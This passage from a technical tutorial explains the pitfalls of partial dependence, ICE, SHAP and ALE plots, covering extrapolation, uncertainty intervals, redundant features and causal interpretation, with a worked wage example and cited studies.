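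Extrapolation can also be accurate. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with two features between −1 and 1, but none with both features above zero. The outcome was 10 times the square of the first feature, plus 1 if the second was at least zero, plus noise. In the empty quadrant, the ICE curves from a random forest rose roughly with the square of the first feature, matching the formula. But the training data contained no evidence for this shape in that quadrant. If the true outcome had been constant there, the training data and the curves would have been the same.

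### SHAP values from invented cases

A partial dependence curve at least shows where it extends past the data, but a SHAP value is a single number that doesn't show how much of it comes from extrapolation. In the wage example, the prediction for a graduate outside the city can take any value without affecting the fit. If it is 0 dollars, C's marginal SHAP values are +1 for degree and +2.5 for city. If it is 40 dollars, they are +6 and −2.5.

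Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, state this as a theorem. They call an explanation of a prediction informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of real cases that was still possible given the prediction alone. Their example has two features, each between 0 and 1. A grid divides the unit square into cells, and the model makes the same prediction, between −1 and 1, everywhere within a cell.

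Marginal SHAP values are informative if cases can occur anywhere in the square. But if every case lies on the diagonal, where the two features are equal, and the model's average prediction is zero, you can't infer anything from marginal SHAP values about the model's predictions for other real cases. Günther and colleagues prove this by showing that any pattern of predictions on the diagonal is compatible with the reported SHAP values, because the predictions off the diagonal, where no case ever falls, can be adjusted to produce those values.

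Real features are rarely this closely tied. The theorem also concerns only what a reader could rule out with certainty, so someone who finds a wage of 40 dollars implausible can still learn something from a SHAP value. The same paper proves that marginal SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even with data throughout the feature space, and becomes informative once the depth has a known limit.

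Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, tested a less extreme case. They simulated two features that were identical except for noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each. The outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus noise, which makes the features about equally important. They drew 200 cases, fitted a neural network and averaged the squared marginal SHAP values of each feature, then repeated this 100 times.

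The scores were about right when averaged over the 100 runs, but an analyst with one dataset has only one run. In many single runs, one feature scored much higher than the other, and which one scored higher varied between runs. Relative to their means, the SHAP scores varied two to four times as much as scores built from accumulated local effects, the method that Zhu and Apley favour.

### Marks, trimming and restricted curves

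The simplest precaution is to mark where the data are. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each ICE curve at the case's actual feature value, and colour the curves by a second feature. In their empty-quadrant example, the curves for cases with a positive second feature have no dots on the right-hand side, which shows that there are no data there. A rug plot can't reveal this gap because it shows one feature at a time.

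The dots changed how they read a neural network's predictions for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted quality score fell as pH increased, then rose. No actual wine of that kind had a pH in the range where the score rose. The network had probably carried over the upward trend from the stronger wines. The method's drawback is that the analyst has to guess which second feature to colour by. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) add in *Model Interpretation* that ICE plots can identify extrapolation but not its severity.

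Trimming the ends of a partial dependence curve, as scikit-learn does by default, removes the extreme values where data are sparse, but the rest of the curve can still depend on predictions for combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data. Trimming also hides the results for people a social scientist may care about most, such as the very poor or the very old.

A more precise option is to draw each ICE curve only over values that are plausible for that person. Hooker and Mentch marked this range by making the line solid within two standard deviations of the value predicted from the other features. They could calculate the range because they had generated the data themselves. With real data, an analyst has to estimate the feature's distribution given all the others. Conditional SHAP requires the same difficult estimate.

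Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts can be strongly misleading. In the original wage model, this means leaving A's row out of the average with a degree. The averages are 11.50 dollars without a degree and 18 with one, a difference of 6.50, although a degree adds exactly 6 dollars for everyone who remains. The extra 50 cents comes from the city premium, because the second average contains only city residents.

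### Accumulated local effects

Averaging changes in prediction instead of levels avoids that mistake. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve for this purpose. It measures how the prediction responds to a small change in a feature, using only people who are already close to that value, and adds up the responses:

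ALE(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z ] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the feature's lowest value to x, and the constant makes the average height of the curve zero. The derivative is the slope of the prediction as feature j changes and the other features stay fixed. The expectation averages this slope over people whose value of feature j is z.

Trees have no useful derivatives, so in practice the calculation uses differences:

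1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually at quantiles so that each contains about the same number of people.
2. For each person, predict the outcome with the feature set to the top of their interval and again with it set to the bottom. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then subtract the mean height over all the people in the data.

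The wage example illustrates this if years of schooling replace "degree". A has 11 years, B has 12, C has 15 and D has 16. As before, only A lives outside the city. The first model predicts 10 + 1.5 × (schooling − 12) + 2 × city. The second makes the same predictions except outside the city, where each year beyond the twelfth adds 3 dollars instead of 1.50. For someone outside the city with 16 years of schooling, the first model predicts 16 dollars and the second predicts 22.

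| Step | People used for ALE | ALE rise, first model | ALE rise, second model | Partial dependence rise, first model | Partial dependence rise, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 years | A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 to 16 years | C and D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |

The ALE curve is the same for both models, because the upper interval contains only C and D, who live in the city. Partial dependence also moves A up to 16 years of schooling, where the two models disagree. After centring, the ALE curve has heights of −6, −3 and +3 dollars at 10, 12 and 16 years. Like SHAP values, these heights are differences from an average.

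ALE is also fast, because it needs only two predictions per person, however many intervals there are. With 10,000 people, that makes 20,000 predictions, whereas a partial dependence curve with 100 grid points needs a million.

The analyst must choose the number of intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which describes a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 quantile intervals for each continuous feature. Using more intervals puts fewer people in each and makes the curve noisier. With fewer intervals, the calculation moves people further from their real values, so some extrapolation returns. Quantile intervals are widest where data are sparse. With 20 intervals for income, the top one covers the richest 5% of people, and the calculation moves each of them from the bottom of that range to the highest income in the sample.

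ALE is a less reliable safeguard when a feature has only two values, because switching between them can't be a small change. In the original example, averaging over the graduates C and D gives 6 dollars for a degree under both wage models. Including A in the average again requires a wage for a graduate outside the city.

The ALE curve's rise of 9 dollars between 10 and 16 years of schooling adds a step measured on A and B to a step measured on C and D, so it doesn't describe how the model's prediction would change for any one person with six more years of schooling. For the same reason, an ALE plot has no natural individual curves that could reveal interactions, although Zhu and Apley construct some by linking similar people in neighbouring intervals.

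### Choosing between partial dependence and ALE

Liu and colleagues prove that the two curves have the same shape if the model is additive or if the features are independent. If the shapes differ by clearly more than noise and the choice of intervals can explain, the model therefore contains an interaction and the features involved are related. In the second wage model, the interaction consists entirely of a prediction that the data do not support.

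When a real interaction causes the gap, there is a good case for partial dependence. It comes from linear models with interactions, which Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, uses to compare what partial dependence, ICE and ALE plots estimate. The simplest such model is f = x₁ × x₂. For any one person, x₂ is fixed and the prediction is a straight line in x₁. The partial dependence curve is also a straight line, with the mean of x₂ as its slope. But if the average of x₂ among people with x₁ = z is c + βz, the ALE curve adds up slopes that change with z and becomes

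c × x₁ + β × x₁² / 2,

apart from a constant. It bends, although nobody's prediction does.

Suppose that a year of schooling adds 1 dollar to the predicted wage in the least skilled occupations and 2 dollars in the most skilled, and that people with more schooling have more skilled jobs. The ICE curves and the partial dependence curve are all straight. The ALE curve gets steeper from left to right because the mix of occupations changes, but a reader could easily take this to mean that each extra year of schooling is worth more than the last.

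One argument for ALE is that its slope at 18 years of schooling describes people who actually have that much schooling. The partial dependence slope there also includes predictions for highly educated people in unskilled jobs, who may not exist. The choice between the two depends on how far the analyst trusts the model for combinations of features that the data don't cover. If there are good reasons to trust a regression formula for those combinations, partial dependence recovers it more faithfully. Such reasons are usually missing for a random forest or a neural network, so ALE is safer.

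### Wages in Portugal

Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026), in *TWICE*, drew both kinds of curve for Portuguese wages, using 3.4 million yearly records from 2012 to 2019 that cover about 750,000 workers and 96,000 firms. Their boosted-tree model predicts log hourly wages from worker and firm characteristics, and explains about half of the variance at firms left out of the training data.

Several of the features Bakirov and colleagues used are closely related. Hardly any 25-year-old has spent ten years at the same firm, for example, so a partial dependence curve for tenure (time with the current employer) includes predictions for very unusual workers. They added ALE curves for this reason. They used 40 grid points for both kinds of curve and showed only the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

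Both methods show predicted wages dipping during the first year of tenure and then rising. The ALE curve for age climbs steeply through the late twenties and thirties and flattens in the forties. The partial dependence curves for the least qualified workers have a similar shape, while those for managers keep rising into the fifties. The comparison is rough because the partial dependence curves separate workers by qualification and the ALE curves pool them. Still, the broad agreement suggests that these patterns don't come from predictions for workers who couldn't exist.

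Bakirov and colleagues base their most striking result on partial dependence alone, with no ALE curve for comparison. Larger firms usually pay more, but the partial dependence curve for firm size was flat or fell slightly. The researchers conclude that size itself has little predictive power once the model accounts for productivity and the kinds of workers a firm employs.

According to their appendix, they produced this curve by setting revenue per worker to its median in every row, varying the number of workers and leaving all other features at their observed values. Those features include total revenue, which the wage model relies on heavily. But a firm's total revenue equals its number of workers times its revenue per worker, so most of these rows describe firms that cannot exist. The curve may be flat because size doesn't matter, or because the model captures the size premium through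 total revenue, which didn't change when size did. ALE would reduce this problem but not remove it, since even a small change in size makes the three numbers inconsistent. A better check would be to recalculate total revenue in every row as the number of workers changes.

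## How much do the results change with another sample, model or coding of the data?

Partial dependence curves and SHAP rankings are estimates, even when data are plentiful. The software averages predictions over a limited number of rows, so a different set of rows can change the result even if the model stays the same. Another sample of people would also produce a different fitted model, and another algorithm might predict just as well but give a different curve. Molnar, Freiesleben and others measure the errors from averaging and from refitting in a paper included in Freiesleben's *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (2022).

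### Error in the average

Each point on a partial dependence curve is an average of n predictions. If the model is fixed, the point's standard error is the standard deviation of those predictions divided by √n. In the wage example, the four predictions with city = 0 are 10, 10, 16 and 16 dollars, so their mean is 13 dollars and the standard error is 1.73. With city = 1, the mean is 15 dollars and the standard error is the same. Because there are only four people, the 95% intervals are wide, from 7.5 to 18.5 dollars for city = 0 and from 9.5 to 20.5 dollars for city = 1.

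The intervals overlap heavily, yet the model adds exactly 2 dollars for every person who lives in the city. The uncertainty is in the level of the curve, which depends on how many graduates are in the sample, and it cancels when we subtract one point from the other. The usual shaded band gives a separate interval for each point, so a reader needs an interval for the difference between two points to tell whether a curve really rises.

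### Error from refitting

An interval for a fixed model is enough to audit that model, but a social scientist usually wants to know about the population. Molnar, Freiesleben and others therefore define the target as the partial dependence curve of the true conditional mean, E[Y | X]. The fitted curve can miss this target because the algorithm is systematically wrong (bias) or because the training sample was unusual (variance). If the algorithm's predictions are right on average over many training samples, so is its partial dependence curve, because the order of averaging over samples and people doesn't matter. Few machine-learning algorithms meet this condition exactly. The target is also undefined where it depends on combinations of features that don't occur in the population. For example, if no graduates live outside the city, there is no average wage for graduates there.

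The variance can be estimated by refitting:

1. Draw a training sample from the data and fit the model to it.
2. Compute the curve on the rows left out.
3. Repeat this m times. At each grid value, calculate the mean height of the m curves and their standard deviation, s.
4. The interval is the mean ± t × s × √(1/m + c), where t comes from the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom and c is the number of test rows divided by the number of training rows.

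The correction c is needed because the refits share much of their data, so they resemble each other more than models fitted to fresh samples would. With 15 refits, each trained on 63.2% of the data, c is about 0.58 and makes the interval three times as wide. If the refitted curves have a standard deviation of 50 cents at some point, the correction raises the margin of error from 28 cents to 86.

In simulations with linear regressions, single trees and random forests, uncorrected 95% intervals contained their target only 33% to 59% of the time, compared with 80% to 98% for corrected intervals. Freiesleben and his co-authors recommend about 15 refits on samples drawn with replacement. Many more refits keep narrowing the intervals, even though the data contain no further information.

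The target in those simulations was the average curve the algorithm would produce over many samples, not the true curve. Refitting can't detect bias, so a straight line fitted to a curved relationship can have a narrow interval around the wrong shape.

Some models provide their own measure of uncertainty, so they don't need to be refitted. *Green Finance and Carbon Emissions* (2025), for example, draws bands from the spread of predictions across many plausible versions of a Bayesian tree model. Such bands reflect uncertainty about the model but not about which rows were averaged. For a correctly specified linear regression, Molnar, Freiesleben and others found that intervals based only on the model's own uncertainty had a coverage of about 35%, compared with about 95% for intervals from refitting. The missing error affects the curve's level but not its slope, because in a linear model a new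 set of rows moves the whole curve up or down.

### Models that predict equally well

Curves can differ between algorithms, and refitting only one algorithm doesn't reveal this. In the Portuguese school example, Freiesleben and colleagues plotted the average predicted mathematics grade among students with each Portuguese grade, and models with similar accuracy gave different curves. Extrapolation is an unlikely cause, because this kind of curve uses realistic combinations of features. The intervals that allowed for refitting were also wide for Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17.

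Correlated features make the choice of algorithm matter more. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) adds up each model's partial dependence curves and checks how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions. With a correlation of 0.85 between features, the R² was 0.885 and 0.905 for two tree ensembles, but only 0.541 and 0.623 for two smooth models. Reweighting the curves raised all four R² values to between 0.80 and 0.95, so the smooth models' curves seem to have been wrong mainly in scale. The tree ensembles probably did better because a tree's predictions stay within the range of its leaves, even for feature combinations that never occur, though the paper didn't test this directly.

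Rankings vary in the same way. The four wage models from the previous section fit the same four people perfectly and differ only in the wage they predict for a graduate outside the city. Their mean absolute marginal SHAP values, in dollars, are:

| Predicted wage, graduate outside the city | Importance of degree | Importance of city |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 3.25 | 0.50 |
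| 22 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

Degree is 1.5 times as important as city in one model and 15 times as important in another. If a model predicted less than 7 dollars for the missing combination, city would rank first.

An analyst can report a feature's importance across every model that predicts almost as well as the best one. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) describes this approach, called model class reliance, and the set of such models, called the Rashomon set. The resulting range, which is not a confidence interval, depends on which kinds of model the analyst includes and how much extra error she allows.

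### Intervals for SHAP importance

Another response is to define importance for the true conditional mean instead of a fitted model. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis do this for marginal SHAP in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. Their target is a feature's mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value in a model that matches the conditional mean exactly.

Putting a fitted model into the formula gives a biased estimate, and the bias usually shrinks too slowly for an ordinary confidence interval to be valid. The method therefore adds a correction for errors in the estimated SHAP values and another based on the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes. Estimating the mean absolute SHAP value takes a further step because |φ| has a sharp corner at zero. The method replaces |φ| with the smooth function |φ| × tanh(β|φ|) and increases β with the sample size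 so that the difference between the two disappears.

The intervals are valid in large samples if the outcome is bounded and the estimates of the conditional mean, the SHAP values and the correction terms improve fast enough as the sample grows. The method also assumes that mixing one person's features with another's always gives a combination that could occur. The wage data violate this assumption if graduates never live outside the city. With five features, the mean squared error of the corrected method's SHAP values fell from 0.681 with 500 cases to 0.141 with 20,000 in Whitehouse and colleagues' simulation. The simulation didn't measure how often the intervals contain the true importance, so their reliability in a typical survey is unknown.

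Gnasso's *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* tests its intervals for conditional SHAP importance. It measures importance by how much knowing a feature reduces the squared error in guessing the model's prediction, averaged over the orders in which features can be added. With 500 cases and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, this coverage fell to 73% and 68% for those two, and larger samples didn't fix it. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when the assumed form of dependence between two features was wrong. Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for a group of features when their correlations reach about 0.9.

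The refitting method also works for mean absolute SHAP values. Golchian and Wright (2025) used it in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* to study missing data, which most surveys have. Filling in each missing value once made the confidence intervals too narrow, because the analysis then treated guesses as observations. Multiple imputation, which fills in each missing value several times and pools the results, usually brought coverage much closer to 95%.

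They also deleted 40% of the values in a dataset of 1,599 red wines and filled the gaps with column averages. The ranking of features stayed broadly the same, but the importance of alcohol, the top feature, fell sharply. The model's mean squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, so someone checking predictive accuracy would have seen little sign of the change.

### Redundant copies

A feature can also look less important because the dataset records it more than once. Suppose the wage survey has five identical "degree" columns, and the model gives each a coefficient of 1.20 dollars instead of giving a single column 6 dollars. The predictions stay the same, but each column's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.60 dollars, a fifth of the original 3, so all five rank below city at 0.75. If the analyst adds up each person's five values before taking absolute values and averaging, the result is 3 dollars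 again.

Conditional SHAP splits the credit among redundant columns even if the model uses only one of them, as in the earlier example of people who live and vote in the city. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves that each of m perfectly redundant features gets 1/m of the credit.

They also added exact copies of features to a dataset used to train malware detectors. The detectors' accuracy didn't change, but in a test with 20 features and one copy of each, the originals lost 49.5% of their SHAP credit. When the number of copies varied from 0 to 100, the average loss was 44.6% for one boosted-tree program, LightGBM, and 37.9% for another, XGBoost. The XGBoost results were erratic, with some groups of features losing over 80% and others briefly gaining.

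Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they attribute the results to which copies the trees split on. A tree can split on a copy only if the model is refitted with the copies included, so the experiment is closer to the example with five education columns than to the proof. It still shows that two similar algorithms can divide credit among identical features very differently.

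### Recoding age and race

Changing how a survey codes one variable can have a similar effect. Suppose a linear model adds 20 cents to the hourly wage for each year of age, and the average age is 42. A 25-year-old's SHAP value for age is 0.20 × (25 − 42) = −3.40 dollars. If the analyst replaces the ages of everyone under 50 with that group's median, say 37, and the overall average stays at 42, the value becomes 0.20 × (37 − 42) = −1 dollar.

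*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested how the coding of age affects its SHAP importance. The study used census data for 46,144 people in Virginia and a boosted-tree model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The researchers grouped age into intervals in different ways and retrained the model each time. For some people, age's importance rank changed by as much as 20 places. Where age had been a person's most important feature, it often fell by three to five places.

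The dataset has only eight features. A feature could move 20 places only because the analysts split each categorical feature into several yes-or-no columns, which SHAP ranks separately. The retrained models had also lost information about age, so part of the fall in importance reflects a real change in what the models used.

In a second experiment, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the data passed to SHAP. Replacing exact ages with 12 intervals moved age from first to fifth in the importance ranking for one person's prediction. They then searched for interval boundaries that would make age look as unimportant as possible. Even with the coarsest grouping, the SHAP values still added up to the model's original yes-or-no prediction for at least 88% of people. In a similar dataset on public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the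 importance of race close to zero, and the SHAP values still added up to the original prediction for 98% of people. An organisation could use such groupings to hide a model's reliance on race from an auditor, and an analyst could produce the same result by accident.

### Comparing two features

A feature can be clearly important even when its rank is uncertain. When Gnasso applied his intervals to a model of concrete strength, all eight features had an importance significantly above zero. Age scored 107.9 and cement 64.7, with standard errors of 5.6 and 5.3, so their order is well supported. Fine aggregate scored 12.1 and slag 10.0, with standard errors of 2.0 and 1.5. The gap between them is about as large as either standard error, so it is too small to establish which is more important in the model.

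To compare two features, an analyst should compute an interval for the difference between their scores. With the refitting recipe, she subtracts one score from the other in every refit and applies the formula to the differences. Eight features make 28 pairs, so if she tests them all, a simple correction for multiple comparisons requires 99.8% intervals instead of 95%.

Before comparing the two features, she should combine redundant measures with each other, combine the separate columns of each categorical feature, and choose the coding without looking at the ranking. She should then repeat the comparison with other algorithms that predict about equally well. If the interval for the difference includes zero, or if an equally accurate model reverses the order, she should report the two features as tied.

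## When can a partial dependence curve be read as a causal effect?

A partial dependence curve shows a causal effect if the model is accurate and its other features are the right ones to hold fixed. Zhao and Hastie trace this to a "curious coincidence" between two formulas. One is Friedman's partial dependence, E[f(x, C)], where C stands for all the other features in the model. The other is the *back-door adjustment* formula, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993:

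E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[ E[Y | X = x, C] ],

where the outer average runs over the distribution of C in the whole population. The left side is the average outcome if someone set the feature to x for everybody. If the model's prediction f(x, C) equals E[Y | X = x, C], the right side is the height of the partial dependence curve at x.

### From the causal effect to the curve

A short derivation shows what has to be true for a partial dependence curve to match the causal effect. Let Y(x) be the outcome a person would have if their feature were x.

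1. The average of Y(x) over everyone equals the average of E[Y(x) | C] over the distribution of C. This is always true.
2. Replace E[Y(x) | C] with E[Y(x) | X = x, C]. This requires that, among people with the same C, those who have the value x would on average do as well at x as those who don't. Statisticians call this condition *ignorability*, or no unmeasured confounding.
3. Replace Y(x) with Y, the outcome in the data. This assumes that people who have the value x show the outcome Y(x). It can fail if "degree" covers very different courses, or if one person's degree changes another person's wage.
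4. Replace E[Y | X = x, C] with f(x, C). This requires the model to be close to the true conditional mean.

The derivation also needs *overlap*, which means that people with the value x exist at every value of C. Otherwise E[Y | X = x, C] is undefined for some of the people in the average.

An analyst can check only part of this list. Test error helps with step 4, but a low error is not enough. In the subscription example by Dillon and colleagues, the model predicted renewals well but got the effect of advertising wrong, even though the dataset contained everything needed for the adjustment. Double machine learning is designed to reduce errors of this kind.

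### The back-door criterion

Whether ignorability holds depends on how the variables affect one another, and Pearl's *back-door criterion* lets an analyst check it on a diagram. The diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and a back-door path is one that starts with an arrow into the feature of interest. The other features C satisfy the criterion if:

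- the feature of interest does not affect any of them, directly or through other variables; and
- they block every back-door path between the feature and the outcome.

C blocks a path if it includes a variable on the path that isn't a collider there. A path through a collider is already blocked, as long as C includes neither the collider nor anything it affects.

Suppose that growing up in a city makes people more likely to get a degree and also raises their pay. This creates the back-door path degree ← city upbringing → wage, and including city upbringing in the model blocks it. But suppose also that parents' schooling affects both where the family lives and whether the child gets a degree, while parents' job contacts affect both where the family lives and what the child later earns. That adds another path:

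degree ← parents' schooling → city upbringing ← job contacts → wage.

City upbringing is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed opens the path. The model must then include parents' schooling or job contacts as well. Zhao and Hastie give an abstract diagram with this structure to show that one variable can be necessary for the adjustment but not enough on its own.

They call the criterion "a fairly strong requirement" for a partial dependence curve. The standard plot averages over every other feature in the model, so a single unsuitable feature can stop the curve from showing a causal effect. Someone predicting wages might include home ownership because it lowers the prediction error. But wages affect who can buy a home, and degrees may too, so the curve for "degree" would no longer show the effect of a degree on wages. The remedy is to fit the model without such features, even if its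 predictions get worse.

If an experimenter assigns the feature at random, no arrows lead into it, so there are no back-door paths. The other features must still be ones the experiment couldn't have changed, such as those recorded before it began.

### Two stories about the same wages

Suppose the wage model is exactly right about the four people, and no unmeasured variable affects both degrees and wages. The curve for "degree" rises by 6 dollars, but whether that is the effect of a degree depends on why graduates live in cities.

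In the *upbringing story*, people who grow up in a city stay there, and growing up there makes them more likely to get a degree. So city is a confounder, the criterion holds, and 6 dollars is the effect of a degree.

In the *moving story*, graduates move to cities because the graduate jobs are there. City is now a mediator, which violates the criterion. A degree raises the average wage by 6 dollars directly. All graduates live in the city, compared with half of non-graduates, so the move adds another 0.5 × 2 = 1 dollar. The total effect is 7 dollars, but the curve shows only the direct 6 dollars.

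Now suppose the survey never recorded where people live. The best model using degrees alone predicts 11 dollars for non-graduates and 18 for graduates, so the curve rises by 7 dollars.

| Story | Effect of a degree | Curve with city in the model | Curve without city |
|---|---|---|---|
| growing up in a city leads to degrees | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| degrees lead people to move to cities | 7 in total, 6 of it direct | 6 | 7 |

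Recording more data therefore gives the right total effect in the upbringing story but the wrong one in the moving story. Both stories produce the same four rows, so no test on these rows can distinguish them, and a larger sample with the same columns wouldn't help. Knowing when the survey measured each variable might help. If "city" means where someone lived at age 14, a later degree can't have affected it, so the moving story is impossible for that column.

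The curve for "city" has to be checked separately. The answers are reversed, so in each story only one of the model's two curves shows a total effect. In the moving story, having a degree confounds the relationship between city and wage, and the curve's rise of 2 dollars is the effect of living in a city. In the upbringing story, a city childhood raises wages partly by making a degree more likely. Two-thirds of the city residents have degrees and nobody outside the city does, so the total effect of growing up in a city is 2 + (2/3 × 6) = 6 dollars, three times what the curve shows.

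Lack of overlap is a separate problem, because the data include no graduates outside the city. The curve for "degree" rises by 6 dollars only because the additive formula assumes such a graduate would earn 16 dollars. In the upbringing story, comparing B with C and D supports an effect of 6 dollars for people from cities, but extending that effect to A relies on additivity. In the moving story, a degree would have taken A to the city, so estimating the total effect doesn't require knowing what a graduate would earn elsewhere.

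### Confounders and mediators in simulations

In *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, Dassen compared partial dependence curves with true effects in simulated data. The models were random forests with two features, X and Z, tested at three sample sizes, from 100 to 10,000, and three levels of noise. When Z was a confounder, the curves for X were close to the true effect, except near the ends of X's range, where they were too flat.

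When Z was a mediator, the curves were much too flat. Each unit of X raised the outcome by 1 directly and by another 1 through Z, so the true total slope was 2. The mismatch got worse as the sample grew, probably because the forest separated the effects of X and Z more accurately, which moved the curve towards the direct effect. An analyst who sees the curve stabilise in larger samples could easily mistake this for convergence to the causal effect. In another simulation, X worked only through Z. The true effect was positive, but the curves sloped downwards in four of the nine combinations of sample size and noise.

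An analyst may only want to know whether a feature has any direct effect, which requires less causal knowledge. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study the average change in prediction when a yes-or-no feature switches from 0 to 1, which is the rise in its partial dependence curve. They give conditions under which this change is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome:

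- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly;
- every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal diagram, and the reverse;
- there are no unobserved variables; and
- the outcome does not affect any of the features.

The analyst doesn't need to know how the features affect one another, so with m features they need to know only m causal orderings instead of about m²/2. But a social survey almost never measures everything relevant. When some causes are unobserved, a feature's curve can change because the feature is a proxy for one of them, as bug reports were for customers' need for the product. A direct cause can also have a flat curve if its effects cancel out, as they did for office and trade jobs.

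### House prices, pollution and distance

Zhao and Hastie applied the criterion to the 506 Boston areas, where predicted house prices dropped sharply once nitrogen oxides reached a certain level. To read that drop as causal, they assume that pollution does not affect any of the other features, which include crime, the number of rooms, the pupil–teacher ratio and the share of poorer residents. They find this reasonable because pollution is more likely to be a result of those features. The causal reading also requires these features to block every back-door path. They describe such assumptions as their subjective judgement, and leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding.

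The assumption about what pollution affects may be wrong, because people who can afford to may leave polluted areas, which would raise the share of poorer residents. That share would then be a mediator, and the curve would leave out the part of pollution's effect on prices that goes through it. The individual curves all drop at about the same pollution level, so pollution changes the model's predictions in much the same way everywhere, but the curves would also look like this if pollution were a proxy for something else.

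Zhao and Hastie find that house prices in the raw data rise with distance from the city's employment centres. In their random forest's curves, however, greater distance lowers the predicted price, mostly very close to the centres. They interpret both patterns causally. They take the raw pattern as the total effect, because location is unlikely to be a result of any other variable in the data. The model's other features include mediators such as crime, so they take its curves as direct effects. On this reading, buyers will pay more to live near the centres, all else being equal, but central areas have drawbacks that outweigh this.

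An ICE curve suits this question better than the averaged partial dependence curve does. It shows the *controlled direct effect*, which is the effect of the feature when the mediators are held at a chosen level. Each curve uses the level for one person or area. If the curves are parallel, a given change in the feature has the same direct effect at every level.

Estimating a direct effect, however, also requires assuming that no unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose the quality of local government affects both crime and house prices but isn't measured. Crime is then a collider between distance and the quality of government, so holding crime fixed biases the estimated direct effect of distance. The raw comparison doesn't have this bias because it doesn't hold crime fixed.

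Knowing when people make decisions can make the criterion more plausible. Zhao and Hastie also studied how often readers shared 39,797 news articles. Editors usually choose the keywords and title near the end of the process, so these choices are unlikely to affect an article's other features. Articles with strongly positive or negative titles got up to 30% more shares in the raw data, but the partial dependence curve showed a difference of at most 10%. Even that may be too high, because editors may write stronger titles for stories they expect to be popular. Expected popularity would then be a confounder, and the other features may capture it poorly.

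Zhao and Hastie conclude that these plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Letting other features respond

Instead of removing mediators from the model, an analyst can let them change. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, in *Causal Dependence Plots*, ask the analyst to supply equations for how the features affect one another. To draw a *total dependence plot*, the analyst then does the following for each case and each value on the grid:

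1. Set the feature of interest to the grid value.
2. Use the equations to recalculate every feature that it affects, keeping the case's own deviation from each equation.
3. Run the model on the new row.

The plot shows the average prediction at each grid value. If, in the equations, the feature affects no other feature, the plot is an ordinary partial dependence curve. In the wage example, the plot for "degree" rises by 6 dollars if the analyst assumes the upbringing story and by 7 dollars if she assumes the moving story, even though the model is the same.

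Their main example concerns parental income P, school funding F and graduates' average starting salary S:

- P is spread evenly between 0 and 1.5
- F = 2P³ + noise
- S = F − P² + noise

If funding is held fixed, higher parental income lowers the salary, since P enters the last equation only as −P². If funding responds to parental income, the average salary is 2P³ − P², which falls slightly until P = 1/3 and then rises. Raising P from 0 to 1.5 therefore changes the average salary by −2.25 directly and by +4.5 in total.

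Loftus and colleagues fitted a random forest to data from these equations. The forest's total dependence plot rose clearly and was close to the truth. Its partial dependence curve rose only weakly, and the ALE and SHAP plots looked similar. A reader could conclude from any of those three that parental income hardly matters.

The partial dependence curve was also wrong as an estimate of the direct effect, because it rose where the true direct effect falls. Income and funding are so closely related that the data contain almost no cases with high income and low funding. The forest probably used income partly as a stand-in for funding. Even a correct causal diagram wouldn't have fixed this, because the problem is a lack of overlap in the data.

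Loftus and colleagues also prove that a partial dependence plot with its ICE curves always shows the *natural direct* dependence of the prediction on the feature, meaning how the prediction changes with that feature when every other feature keeps its observed value. They describe this as the first universally valid causal interpretation of these plots. But the theorem is about the model's output, as they acknowledge, and it follows almost immediately from how the curves are drawn. Like the earlier result that marginal SHAP describes interventions on a program's inputs, it doesn't establish what affects actual wages or salaries.

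Recalculating features is particularly useful when one feature is defined by others. Loftus and colleagues give the example of a model that includes population, GDP and GDP per capita, where it makes no sense to change one and hold the other two fixed. Total revenue in the Portuguese wage model is also defined by other features, so it can be recalculated with arithmetic, without a causal theory.

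For most other features, writing down the equations is much harder than drawing arrows. The analyst has to say how strongly a degree affects where people live, and at what values of the other features. Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the plot under several candidate causal models and shading the area between the results. They do this for the salary example, with one model in which income affects funding and another in which it doesn't. The shaded area covers the true curve only if one of the candidates is about right, and it is not a confidence region.

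### Causal readings of ALE curves

ALE curves avoid most of the unrealistic combinations of feature values, but reading them as causal effects also requires causal assumptions, and these depend on whether the other features are mediators or confounders.

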